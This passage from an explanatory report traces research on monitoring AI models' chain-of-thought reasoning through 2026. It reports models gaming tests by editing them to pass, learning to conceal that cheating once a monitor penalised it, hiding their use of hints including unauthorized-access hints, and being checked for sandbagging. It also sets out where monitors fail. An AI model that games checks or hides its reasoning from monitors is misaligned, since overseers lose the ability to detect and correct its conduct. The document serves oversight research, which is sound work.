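To test whether the model would cheat, the researchers let it edit the tests and the testing software but told it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's changes to the tests. In ordinary training, where only passing mattered, the model soon learned that changing the tests was easier than solving the problem, and it cheated more and more. Its reasoning openly described the cheating, and by halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly every case.

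The researchers then trained another copy, which had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. This copy wrote more honest solutions than the first and cheated less often. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In one example, the model suggested a few ways to fix the problem, named some functions to double-check, and then changed a test so it would pass whatever the code did.

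The penalty therefore taught the model both to solve some tasks honestly and to conceal some of its cheating. Early in training, the penalized model solved more tasks honestly than the unpenalized one and cheated no more often. A developer would want to stop training at that point, but the researchers could identify that point only because they had built tasks with a cheat they could detect independently. On ordinary tasks, a developer would see only that the alarms had stopped, and couldn't tell whether the model had stopped cheating or had just stopped writing about it.

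Lanham had warned about this concealment when she proposed fine-tuning a model on people's ratings of its reasoning. Human raters who see only the text would face the same problem as GPT-4o, though the experiment doesn't show that every use of such ratings is harmful.

To test blocking, the researchers let each model make up to 32 attempts, stopping when the monitor accepted one. Midway through training, the monitor often rejected all 32 from the ordinarily trained model, so blocking could use 32 times as much computing and still yield no accepted attempt. The share of accepted attempts that were cheats stayed low for this model but rose quickly for the penalized model after about the first quarter of training.

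To keep the reasoning informative, a developer may have to release a slightly less capable model or spend more to run it. Baker and colleagues called this a "monitorability tax" and thought it might be worth accepting. It is a version of the competitiveness penalty that critics raised in 2022.

One artificial feature of the experiment was that the monitor could not see the model's code. Edited tests would have been obvious there, so a monitor with full access would presumably have caught many of these cheats. Baker and colleagues also thought that a complex cheat would be harder to carry out without reasoning about it openly, though they expected this to become easier as models improved.

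They acknowledged that their own repairs could have an effect similar to the penalty's, though much weaker. If developers fix only the faulty tasks that the monitor flags, training continues to reward the cheats it misses. The team had found no evidence of this so far, but the possibility means that even a monitor kept out of the reward could influence what a model learns to write.

### Predicting behavior without a full record

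Lanham's 2022 proposal required the written reasoning to help cause the answer. Baker and colleagues required only that a reader could use the text to predict a particular property of the model's behavior, such as whether it had cheated. They called this monitorability and counted a chain of thought as faithful with respect to that property if it contained all the information needed to predict it.

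Text can meet this standard without affecting the answer. A model might decide what to do entirely in its activations, then write an accurate account of the decision that an overseer could use. The 2023 tests that cut or corrupted the reasoning don't measure monitorability directly, because text that determines the answer can still leave out what the overseer needs.

When a monitor fails, it can be hard to tell why. The researchers imagined a model that decides Sally is the better candidate for a job but recommends Tim because it doesn't want to hire a woman. If it writes this in French, a monitor that reads only English will miss it, but a bilingual monitor would not. If every available monitor fails, the model may have left the reason out or written it in a form that none of them can read.

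### Hints that the reasoning left out

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported much less encouraging results. Like Turpin's team in 2023, the researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, but they used two models trained to reason, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article about the study, the researchers used six kinds of hint. In some, a Stanford professor or the user suggested an answer. In another, a distinctive symbol marked the suggested answers in a set of examples. The more troubling hints included a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and giving it the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check whether that model's chain of thought mentioned the hint.

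The Decoder reported that Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. For the potentially harmful hints, the rates fell to 20% and 29%. Both models did better than versions without reasoning training, but an overseer would still have missed the hint's influence most of the time. Claude's misleading explanations, which left out the hint, were longer on average than those that mentioned it (2,064 tokens versus 1,439).

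More reinforcement learning increased disclosure at first, but the gains soon leveled off, and disclosure never exceeded 28% on MMLU, the set of exam questions used in the 2023 tests, or 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw, but disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases.

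These percentages depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and judge the responses. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) adapted the six hints for 12 open models and found that R1 disclosed them 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of disclosure, and the company hosting R1 may have updated it. Across the 12 models, disclosure ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. Young's other judging method, which searched for keywords before using a panel of models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%.

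Young also found that models disclosed 79.4% of the hints that came from unauthorized access, but only 53.9% of those that came from a professor and 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. If this pattern holds generally, an overseer is more likely to learn that a model used stolen information than that it deferred to someone. Chen's results suggest the opposite for harmful hints, so it is too early to rely on either pattern.

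OpenAI caught 95% of cheating by reading the reasoning, while Anthropic found that models disclosed less than 2% of it, partly because the two teams measured different things. OpenAI's monitor could also see the model's actions and only had to recognize cheating, while Anthropic's judge looked for a reference to the hint. The tasks were also very different. *Reasoning for No Reason* points out that a model given the answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't need to reason, because it can simply repeat the letter. A model that has to get a large program past its tests usually needs to look through the files and work out where the checks are weak.

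But this doesn't fully explain OpenAI's result. Exiting a program early takes one line of code. The penalized model evidently didn't need to write down its intention, since it went on changing tests without doing so. The ordinary model was therefore probably open about the same simple cheat out of habit, and training could remove that habit.

### When using the hint takes work

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests how much the difficulty of the hint matters. It distinguishes chains of thought that are post-hoc rationalizations from those that are part of the computation, which the model could not complete without them. The real reason for an answer need not appear in a rationalization, but when the model needs the chain of thought to complete the computation, at least some of the real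 work has to appear in the text.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it on more models. The original experiment gave Google's Gemini models GPQA questions with two kinds of hint, both pointing to a wrong answer. The simple hint gave the answer in a tag near the question. The complex hint gave a rule for working it out, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. The model had to turn X into 23 and D into 3, add them to get 26, and find the remainder after dividing by 4, which is 2, or option C. The researchers checked by hand that the models could not reliably do this without writing it out.

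The Gemini models often followed the simple hint and frequently concealed doing so. They chose the complex hint's answer only slightly more often than they would have without the hint, and when they did follow the hint, they often wrote out the calculation.

Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 models from six families on 60 questions that each model could usually answer correctly without a hint. They measured how often a model followed a hint to a wrong answer without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. With simple hints, this adjusted rate ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. The highest rate with complex hints was 17 points, for a Qwen model given a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly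 often, but it almost always showed the calculation.

This is good evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to Gemini, but most of the models didn't reveal using the complex hint because they mostly didn't use it. They may have been unable to work it out silently, or less willing to follow a suspicious instruction once they had to spell it out. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first depends on a limit to what the models can do.

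METR's August 2025 study dealt with this better by using questions that models could not feasibly answer without a clue. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using it. The model did not have to mention the clue, because the steps it worked through showed where the answer came from.

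Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used AI systems to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating.

In a talk later that year, Korbak said that people sometimes overstated the problem of unfaithful reasoning because researchers had focused on tasks where models didn't need to reason in text. This criticism is fair for sabotage or elaborate plots, but weaker for flattery and prejudice, which take hardly any reasoning.

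The line between hard and easy tasks also varies by model. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much a chain of thought improved each model's accuracy at decoding a hint. When the hint required multiplying large numbers, most models needed the chain of thought. It raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's by no more than 12. If a developer shows that one model must write out a dangerous calculation, that is therefore only weak evidence that the next model must too.

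Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, looked at hard questions that models had answered correctly and asked whether a person could follow the written reasoning to the same answer. The five models they tested scored between 95% and 99%. But a complete argument for a correct answer is weak evidence that a model would write down a motive it had reason to hide, and the researchers warned that their test does not replace trying to make models evade a monitor.

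### Reasoning that models write out of habit

Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually wrote out the steps for decoding a complex hint, even when they could decode it without a chain of thought. The researchers had expected models to use the easier complex hints silently. For every combination of model and hint type, models followed the hint without showing the work at most 30% of the time. Nobody had told the models to hide anything, and the researchers suspected that training had reinforced the habit of working in writing.

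The researchers looked at how this habit changed during the training of OLMo-3, whose developers have published versions from each stage. They added simple hints to 100 exam questions. After being trained to imitate examples of reasoning, the model followed 19% of the hints and concealed its use of 43% of those. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint pointed to a different one, and openly chose the hinted answer anyway. In one case, it wrote that it would go with B, "but I'm not sure why".

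The next stage trained the model to prefer some responses over others. The model then followed fewer hints (15%) but concealed 57% of those it followed. It tended to look for a new argument that led to the hinted answer and present this as its own insight, without describing the conflict. A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced hint-following to 10% without significantly changing the rate of concealment. This result comes from one model and one set of questions, but it shows that a model can become harder to mislead and less open at the same time. A developer who measured only hint-following would see steady improvement and miss the increase in concealment.

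### Why researchers across the laboratories saw an opportunity

By July 2025, there was enough evidence for a joint position paper by Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Four others endorsed the paper, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues gave two separate reasons to expect monitoring to work.

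One is necessity, since a transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps in a forward pass and so has to use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, where people can normally understand what it writes. Korbak and colleagues call this the externalized reasoning property. It is close to the second and third of Roger's 2023 hypotheses and has the same gap, because a model could write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations.

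The other is propensity. Models often write down their intentions even when they could act without doing so. Researchers had already used these written intentions to spot cheating, find faults in their tests, and notice models that were pretending to share their developers' goals. In his talk, Korbak added that models often failed to keep information out of their reasoning even when researchers told them to.

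The two reasons justify different levels of confidence. If a dangerous task requires written reasoning and that reasoning is readable, a clean record is some evidence that the model wasn't attempting the task. If the model merely tends to write down its intentions, a monitor can catch some bad behavior, but a clean record is very weak evidence that there was none. Korbak and colleagues said it was unclear how much of monitoring's success so far came from each. OpenAI's penalty experiment suggests that, for simple cheats at least, much of it came from models' tendency to write down their intentions.

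They described several ways in which reasoning that a model has to write could stop protecting people:

- The harmful action may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.
- Models may become able to do more complex reasoning in their activations, so fewer tasks require text.
- Developers may adopt designs like Coconut, which let a model reason at length without writing.
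- Large amounts of reinforcement learning may make the text drift away from ordinary language, since the reward depends only on the result.
- A model that knows people are monitoring it may deliberately disguise the reasoning it has to write.

The habit of writing down intentions is easier to lose. It could disappear in the following ways:

- Developers may reward reasoning that is short, inoffensive or in a certain style.
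- Training on final answers may affect the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both.
- People who rate answers may also see the reasoning, and their reactions to it may influence later rewards.
- A model may learn that someone reads its reasoning and simply leave things out.

By November, Korbak said models were already using some words in idiosyncratic ways, though it wasn't clear how much this hindered monitoring. He thought the most worrying threat was probably a move to models that reason in their activations.

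### What they asked developers to do

Korbak and colleagues made three recommendations:

1. Develop good ways to measure how monitorable a model's reasoning is, and agree on standard ones.
2. Publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the safety reports that companies release with their models.
3. Take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

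For example, a developer whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version. A developer considering a new design with unreadable reasoning would have to weigh the loss of oversight and, if it released the model, explain the decision in the system card.

The paper set no minimum standard and allowed for trade-offs. The researchers thought a developer might be right to supervise the reasoning directly if doing so made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor. They warned that a firm promise to preserve chains of thought in their current form could rule out better safety methods. They also declined to say whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Users might report problems the company had missed, but their access would add to the pressure to clean up the text.

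This flexibility was reasonable given how little anyone knew in mid-2025, but it left every difficult decision to companies that compete with one another. A company could also follow all three recommendations without running a monitor where it was needed. OpenAI has said its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident, but the system wasn't running at the time.

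*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. It covers five items: whether qualified outsiders could see the raw reasoning and details of the model's design, how readable the reasoning was, how faithful it was, how much harmful behavior the monitor missed, and how much better monitoring worked when the monitor read the reasoning instead of only watching actions. No company had disclosed all five, though each had been disclosed by at least one. Most of the results came from the companies' private tests, which outsiders could not repeat or easily compare.

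The third recommendation has had less visible effect. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models, but released it anyway. Davies and Bearman concluded that reputational damage may not be enough to make a company keep its models' reasoning readable.

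## December 2025 to March 2026: measuring how readable the reasoning is and what it costs

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to agree on ways to measure how monitorable a model's reasoning is. That December, OpenAI published a set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In March 2026, OpenAI added a measure of how well models can control what they write while reasoning. Both gave fairly reassuring results for the models of the time.

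### Three kinds of test

OpenAI's 13 tests use 24 environments and fall into three groups. In each test, a monitor reads a model's reasoning and tries to predict something about the model's behavior. Emmons and colleagues had instead scored whether a person could follow the reasoning to the answer.

Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt. One test adds a hint to a graduate-level science question, as Anthropic's 2025 study did, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the hint influenced the answer. Others give the model a reason to answer badly on purpose, or suggest a wrong moral judgment to it.

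Process tests use problems with only a few routes to the right answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) describes one that uses physics questions. Each question comes with a list of the sets of theorems that can solve it. When the model answers correctly, the monitor should be able to find one complete set in the reasoning.

Outcome-property tests concern the result itself. In one, the researchers ask the model a question about a chart but remove the image. The monitor predicts whether the model will admit that the chart is missing or mislead the user by answering anyway.

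### How the score works

The score combines the monitor's true positive rate, which is how often it flags cases that have the property, and its true negative rate, which is how often it does not flag cases that lack the property.

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model misleads the user about the missing chart in 50 of 200 runs. The monitor flags 40 of those 50 runs and 15 of the 150 honest ones. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 135 ÷ 150 = 0.9, so its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every run would catch every lie but score 0. One that guessed, flagging half the runs at random, would score about 0.25.

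Intervention tests need another step, because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint caused. Suppose the model chooses option B in 20% of runs without the hint and 50% of runs with it. The hint then accounts for at least 30 of every 50 B answers, or 60%. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, derive the resulting rule:

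true positive rate = the smaller of 1 and (share of B answers flagged ÷ share the hint must have caused)

A monitor that flags 45% of the B answers scores 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, and one that flags 60% or more scores 1. This is generous, since a monitor could score 1 even if it flagged the wrong B answers.

A model can score well on monitorability evaluations without writing everything down. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that knows the same fact can still follow the reasoning.

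### Longer reasoning was easier to monitor

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. In almost every test, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Monitorability also rose as models reasoned for longer. The main exception was Scruples, the test with the wrong moral judgments, where the monitor could rarely tell that the model was deferring to the user. Turpin had found the same weakness in 2023.

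The researchers also tried asking the model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and gave the monitor both the old and new chains of thought. This helped, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than they would tell the user. A developer could limit the extra computing by using this method only for suspicious cases.

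### Reinforcement learning and the "free gift"

Korbak and colleagues had worried that large amounts of reinforcement learning would make reasoning harder to read. OpenAI found that the scores rose at first and then changed little during two of its largest training runs. It acknowledged that two runs can't show what would happen with much more training.

Guan and colleagues later traced an apparent decline on one test late in training to a flaw in the scoring. The test measured whether the monitor could tell when a model was deliberately giving wrong answers. By that stage, the model had mostly stopped responding to the incentive to fail. But even when an incentive has no effect, chance will produce slightly more wrong answers on about half the problems. The original method kept those problems and penalized the monitor for not detecting an influence that wasn't there.

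The corrected method uses 60% of the runs on each problem to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, and the rest to calculate the score. From about step 600 of training, fewer than a tenth of the problems qualified, so the team could no longer report a reliable score. The correction removed a false alarm, but it also showed that these tests have less to measure as models misbehave less often.

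Other researchers had called the early improvement a "free gift", because nobody had trained the models to be monitorable. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found in February that it depended on the training data. They trained two small open models, with 1.5 and 4 billion weights, on different kinds of problem and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. These are the average changes in score:

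| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types together | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column records the highest score in each period, so random variation probably inflates it a little. Still, the pattern suggests that developers could try adding a stage of training on instructions alone. When Xiong and colleagues did this with models already trained on everything else, the peak score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller one. Models that got better at the tasks did not reliably become easier to monitor.

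Xiong and colleagues' explanation for the higher scores is less encouraging. As scores rose, the models' answers drew more on the prompt and less on the written reasoning, as measured by the network's attention. A model might therefore do well on hint tests because it keeps referring to the prompt, even if its reasoning has little effect on its answer. They warned of a "false sense of monitorability". To test whether the reasoning affected the answer, they changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed too. It usually did for the high-scoring versions of the 4-billion-weight model, but the smaller model's results were more mixed.

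Xiong and colleagues also found lower scores on harder questions. This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's 2025 finding that models reveal more when a hint is hard to use, but DeepMind varied the difficulty of the hint, not the question. A model that can't solve a hard question may copy an easy hint, which it can do without writing out any work.

### The monitorability tax

A larger network does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more reasoning in its activations. To measure how this affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a series of models in which the largest used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. It trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared their monitorability scores at equal levels of ability.

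To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each token from a large model takes 10 units of compute and each token from a small model takes 1.

1. The large model reasons briefly. It writes 1,000 tokens per question, gets 70% right and costs 10,000 units.
2. The small model also gets 70% right, but it has to write 20,000 tokens and costs 20,000 units.
3. More of the small model's work is in its text, so the monitor does better. Its score might be 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the large model.
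4. With the same 20,000 units, the large model could have written 2,000 tokens and got 73% right.

A developer who chooses the small model therefore pays twice as much for the same accuracy, or loses three points of accuracy for the same money. This is the monitorability tax that Baker and colleagues had described, and OpenAI uses the term for both the extra computing and the lost ability. OpenAI's real results showed the same tradeoff. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one running at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. Using the extra computing on the smaller model instead of the larger one led to only a small loss of ability.

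This is the clearest measurement of the competitiveness penalty that critics foresaw in 2022. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured a loss of 4.2 percentage points from splitting questions into separate calls, which few developers wanted to do anyway. OpenAI measured the penalty in a choice that every developer makes, between a bigger model and a longer chain of thought. It also came close to testing Lanham's suggestion to use a smaller or shallower network and hope that longer reasoning would make up the difference, which it mostly did in this experiment.

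The result supports Lanham more than her critics on ability, but it doesn't settle the commercial question. A company that pays the tax has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and its users may wait longer for answers, a delay that OpenAI left out of the comparison. Replacing a large model with a smaller one that writes more also works best when the large model is reasoning briefly. At full effort, the large model may give better answers than any smaller model can, however much the smaller one writes.

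OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and the medium-sized model's results were noticeably out of line with the others. OpenAI also measured ability on the same kinds of task it used in training. The tax might be larger on unfamiliar tasks, where knowledge stored in a bigger network could matter more than extra reasoning.

### What a good score doesn't establish

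OpenAI's own use of the scores gave the first reason to question them. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026, updated in April) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking was somewhat less monitorable on average than GPT-5 Thinking and slightly more monitorable than GPT-5.2 Thinking. Most of the decline came from two tests, one for scheming and one in which remembered facts about the user could bias the model's advice.

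OpenAI's staff read the disputed cases and mostly blamed the tests. On the memory test, the model's reasoning often referred to the remembered fact and seemed to use it, so the monitor flagged it. A separate grader then judged the final advice unbiased, so the flag counted as a false alarm. On the scheming test, the monitor flagged behavior that looked generally suspicious, while the grader checked for one specific failure. OpenAI said it would leave both tests out of future system cards until it had fixed them.

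That explanation is plausible, but GPT-5.4 wrote much shorter chains of thought than GPT-5 on these two tests. Shorter reasoning usually lowers the score, so some of the decline may be real.

The memory problem is an example of a more general one. Bürger and colleagues argue that intervention tests usually can't provide reliable true negatives. When a model sees a hint for B and answers C, the test records that the hint had no effect, but the model may have considered the hint and reacted against it. A monitor that correctly reports this influence is scored as wrong. Half of OpenAI's score therefore depends on labels that may be wrong.

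Intervention tests also make models hard to compare, because they count only the problems on which the hint changed a model's answers, and different hints work on different models. Two models' scores on the same test can therefore be based on different questions. Duzan and Stickland (2026) point out a similar difficulty within OpenAI's set of tests in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. Some of the tests openly pressure the model to hide something, for example by giving it a secret side-task, while others influence it only implicitly. The two groups use different tasks, so a gap between their detection rates could come from either the type of influence or the task.

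DeepMind had argued that monitoring works when a model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer. Bürger and colleagues' main experiment challenges this argument, which is the basis for the whole approach. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read patient records and choose among 10 thyroid conditions. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without writing any reasoning, so the reasoning it wrote can't have been a justification for an answer it had already reached.

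They then removed one fact from each record and sampled the reasoning again, up to 2,000 times. The patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) had influenced at least 24%. The models almost never gave either fact as a reason in their written reasoning, although they often copied out the whole record first.

The researchers tested whether the model did the hard part of the diagnosis in writing and took the patient's sex into account silently at the end. They let the model reason without the fact until it had settled on an answer, then added the fact and made it answer at once. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the written reasoning, which the fact changed without being mentioned there.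 Zaman and Srivastava had found the same thing with hints in 2025.

So the necessity argument needs to be narrower. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable only when the behavior of interest takes many consecutive steps, as DeepMind's difficult hints did. They haven't tested this, and their models had at most 31 billion weights and were doing harmless tasks. Their score also leaves out the true negative rate, so a model that labeled every fact in the record important would get full marks.

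### Can a model control what it writes?

All these tests measure reasoning that models have little incentive to disguise. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* examined whether models could disguise it if they tried. It is hard to create every situation in which a model might try to evade a monitor, so as a simpler substitute, the researchers told models how their reasoning should look and measured how often they complied. This rate is the model's chain-of-thought controllability.

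The test set, CoT-Control, pairs more than 13,000 existing problems with instructions for how the model writes its reasoning, such as using only lowercase or ending every sentence with a given word. The model must still solve the problem. In one example, it must think through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome".

OpenAI tested whether 13 models obeyed instructions about their reasoning. The leading models at the time did so between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The Decoder reported a wider range, up to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI probably didn't count as current because it was a year old by then. The same models obeyed instructions about their final output much more often, between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

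The models understood the instructions they failed to follow. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, when told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, wrote that it had slipped up, and then used it four more times. Models also tended to discuss the instruction in their reasoning, which would make attempts at concealment easy to spot.

Three things affected the scores:

- Larger open models had somewhat more control, although the effect leveled off at the largest sizes.
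- Models had less control when they reasoned for longer.
- Reinforcement learning reduced control. The score of one small OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics.

Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score by at most four percentage points. The researchers also used a program to search for prompts that would increase obedience, but the improvements mostly disappeared when the models were given new kinds of instructions.

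OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning when asked will probably struggle to keep a whole plan out. The results on length and reinforcement learning were also convenient, since developers were making models more capable through longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. If the pattern held, the most capable reasoning models would be the least able to disguise their reasoning.

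Low controllability is evidence that a model would struggle to disguise its reasoning if it decided to evade its monitor, but it provides little evidence about what training can teach. In OpenAI's own 2025 experiment, a model learned to stop describing its cheating after training penalized it for setting off a monitor. Nobody had instructed it to hide anything, so it didn't need to be good at following instructions about its reasoning. OpenAI accepted that low controllability doesn't guarantee monitorability by itself.

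There were also early signs that the low scores might not last. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note for METR, pointed out that controllability had risen from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and found that a small amount of training raised it in open models. OpenAI didn't know why the scores were low, so it had no strong grounds for predicting they would stay low.

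OpenAI began publishing controllability scores with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which obeyed the instructions in 0.3% of chains of thought that were 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2 scored 0.2% at that length and 15.4% on average across all lengths. An overall average can therefore make a model that writes short chains of thought look much better at disguising its reasoning than one that writes long ones.

Van Deventer and colleagues compared 12 open models and found that those with higher controllability were not consistently harder to monitor, although the comparison is only suggestive with so few models.

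These results all describe models available by early 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor. The news site Forkast reported that the model also had a controllability of 60.9%.

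## September to December 2026: models do more without writing it down

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and warned that its reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models'. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company found that Astra often wrote shorter chains of thought, which left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning.

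In March, OpenAI had been reassured by how poorly models controlled their own reasoning. Astra controlled its reasoning far better, and it could also solve much harder problems without writing any reasoning down. These changes weaken both reasons Korbak and colleagues gave for monitoring in 2025. A model has less need to write its reasoning down if it can solve problems without doing so, and it may stop writing down its intentions if it can control what it writes.

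Other results looked better. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many of the more serious misalignment alarms as Sol. Some of this drop is probably real improvement, but a model whose reasoning contains less evidence will also set off fewer alarms, so the count can't show how much Astra improved.

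### Measuring unwritten reasoning in minutes

Researchers adapted METR's time horizon to measure no-chain-of-thought ability:

1. They collect problems and estimate how long a person would take to solve each one.
2. They make the model answer immediately and check that it wrote no reasoning.
3. They correct its success rate for lucky guesses.
4. They fit a curve to the success rates and find the human time at which it crosses 50%.

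The curve has this form:

share solved = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports one fit for Astra with a horizon of 18.7 minutes and a k of about 0.55. On that fit, Astra solves 80% of problems that take a person 1.5 minutes, half of those that take 18.7 minutes, and about a third of those that take an hour. Because success falls so gradually, a small change in the scores can change the horizon a lot.

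The 18.7-minute horizon describes how hard the problems are for people. Astra does not spend that long on them, and it may not do anything like 18.7 minutes of human thinking. A network can do many things at once that a person has to do in turn, and it may have memorized what a person would have to work out.

### Astra passes a forecast for 2028

*Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by the same researchers, looked at models released between 2019 and April 2026 and predicted that the no-chain-of-thought horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September they estimated that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

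The range is wide because Astra had nearly exhausted the test. The suite has 37 benchmarks, 31 of which need only a very short answer, and Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37. If a model succeeds on almost everything, the researchers have few failures from which to work out where its ability ends. Their result then depends heavily on how they handle the missing harder problems:

| Benchmarks used in the fit | 50% horizon |
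|---|---|
| The 31 short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours |
| The same, plus 10 imaginary ones of 2 to 96 hours that Astra always fails | 18.7 minutes |
| Only those on which Astra's results vary enough | 9.2 minutes |

A reader asked what justified the imaginary failures, since the fitted curve did not predict them. One of the researchers replied that the curve was uninformative once a model had solved most of the tasks, and that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles. With only three imaginary benchmarks, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, the middle estimate was 43 minutes. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes the published range depend partly on judgment about tests that nobody ran.

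The comparison with earlier models is uncertain too. *Think Fast* put GPT-5.5's horizon at 3 minutes, with a range from under a minute to 62 minutes, which contains Astra's entire range. Across the 16 benchmarks that individually give a usable horizon for Astra, the median is also only 2 or 3 minutes, but this excludes the benchmarks Astra has almost solved, where it is most capable.

The raw scores are better evidence of a change. When the models answered without written reasoning, Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and averaged 19.5 percentage points higher. Its gains were uneven:

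| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chained look-ups, each needing the last result | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

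The researchers told Astra to answer at once more firmly than they had told GPT-5.5, and took one answer per question instead of eight. They doubted that either difference mattered much. The largest gains came mostly on tasks with several dependent steps, which a single forward pass is supposed to handle badly. Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without an error.

In another test, the researchers added a list of counting numbers after each question. The numbers contained no useful information, but adding 500 of them raised Astra's accuracy in competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points. In 2022 and 2023, Wei's and Lanham's teams had found that rows of dots did not help their models. The numbers give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel before it answers, though they add no layers. The effect was small or absent on most of the other tasks, and accuracy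 fell on one test of strategic reasoning. Still, the result undermines the earlier assurance that meaningless text cannot help a model reason.

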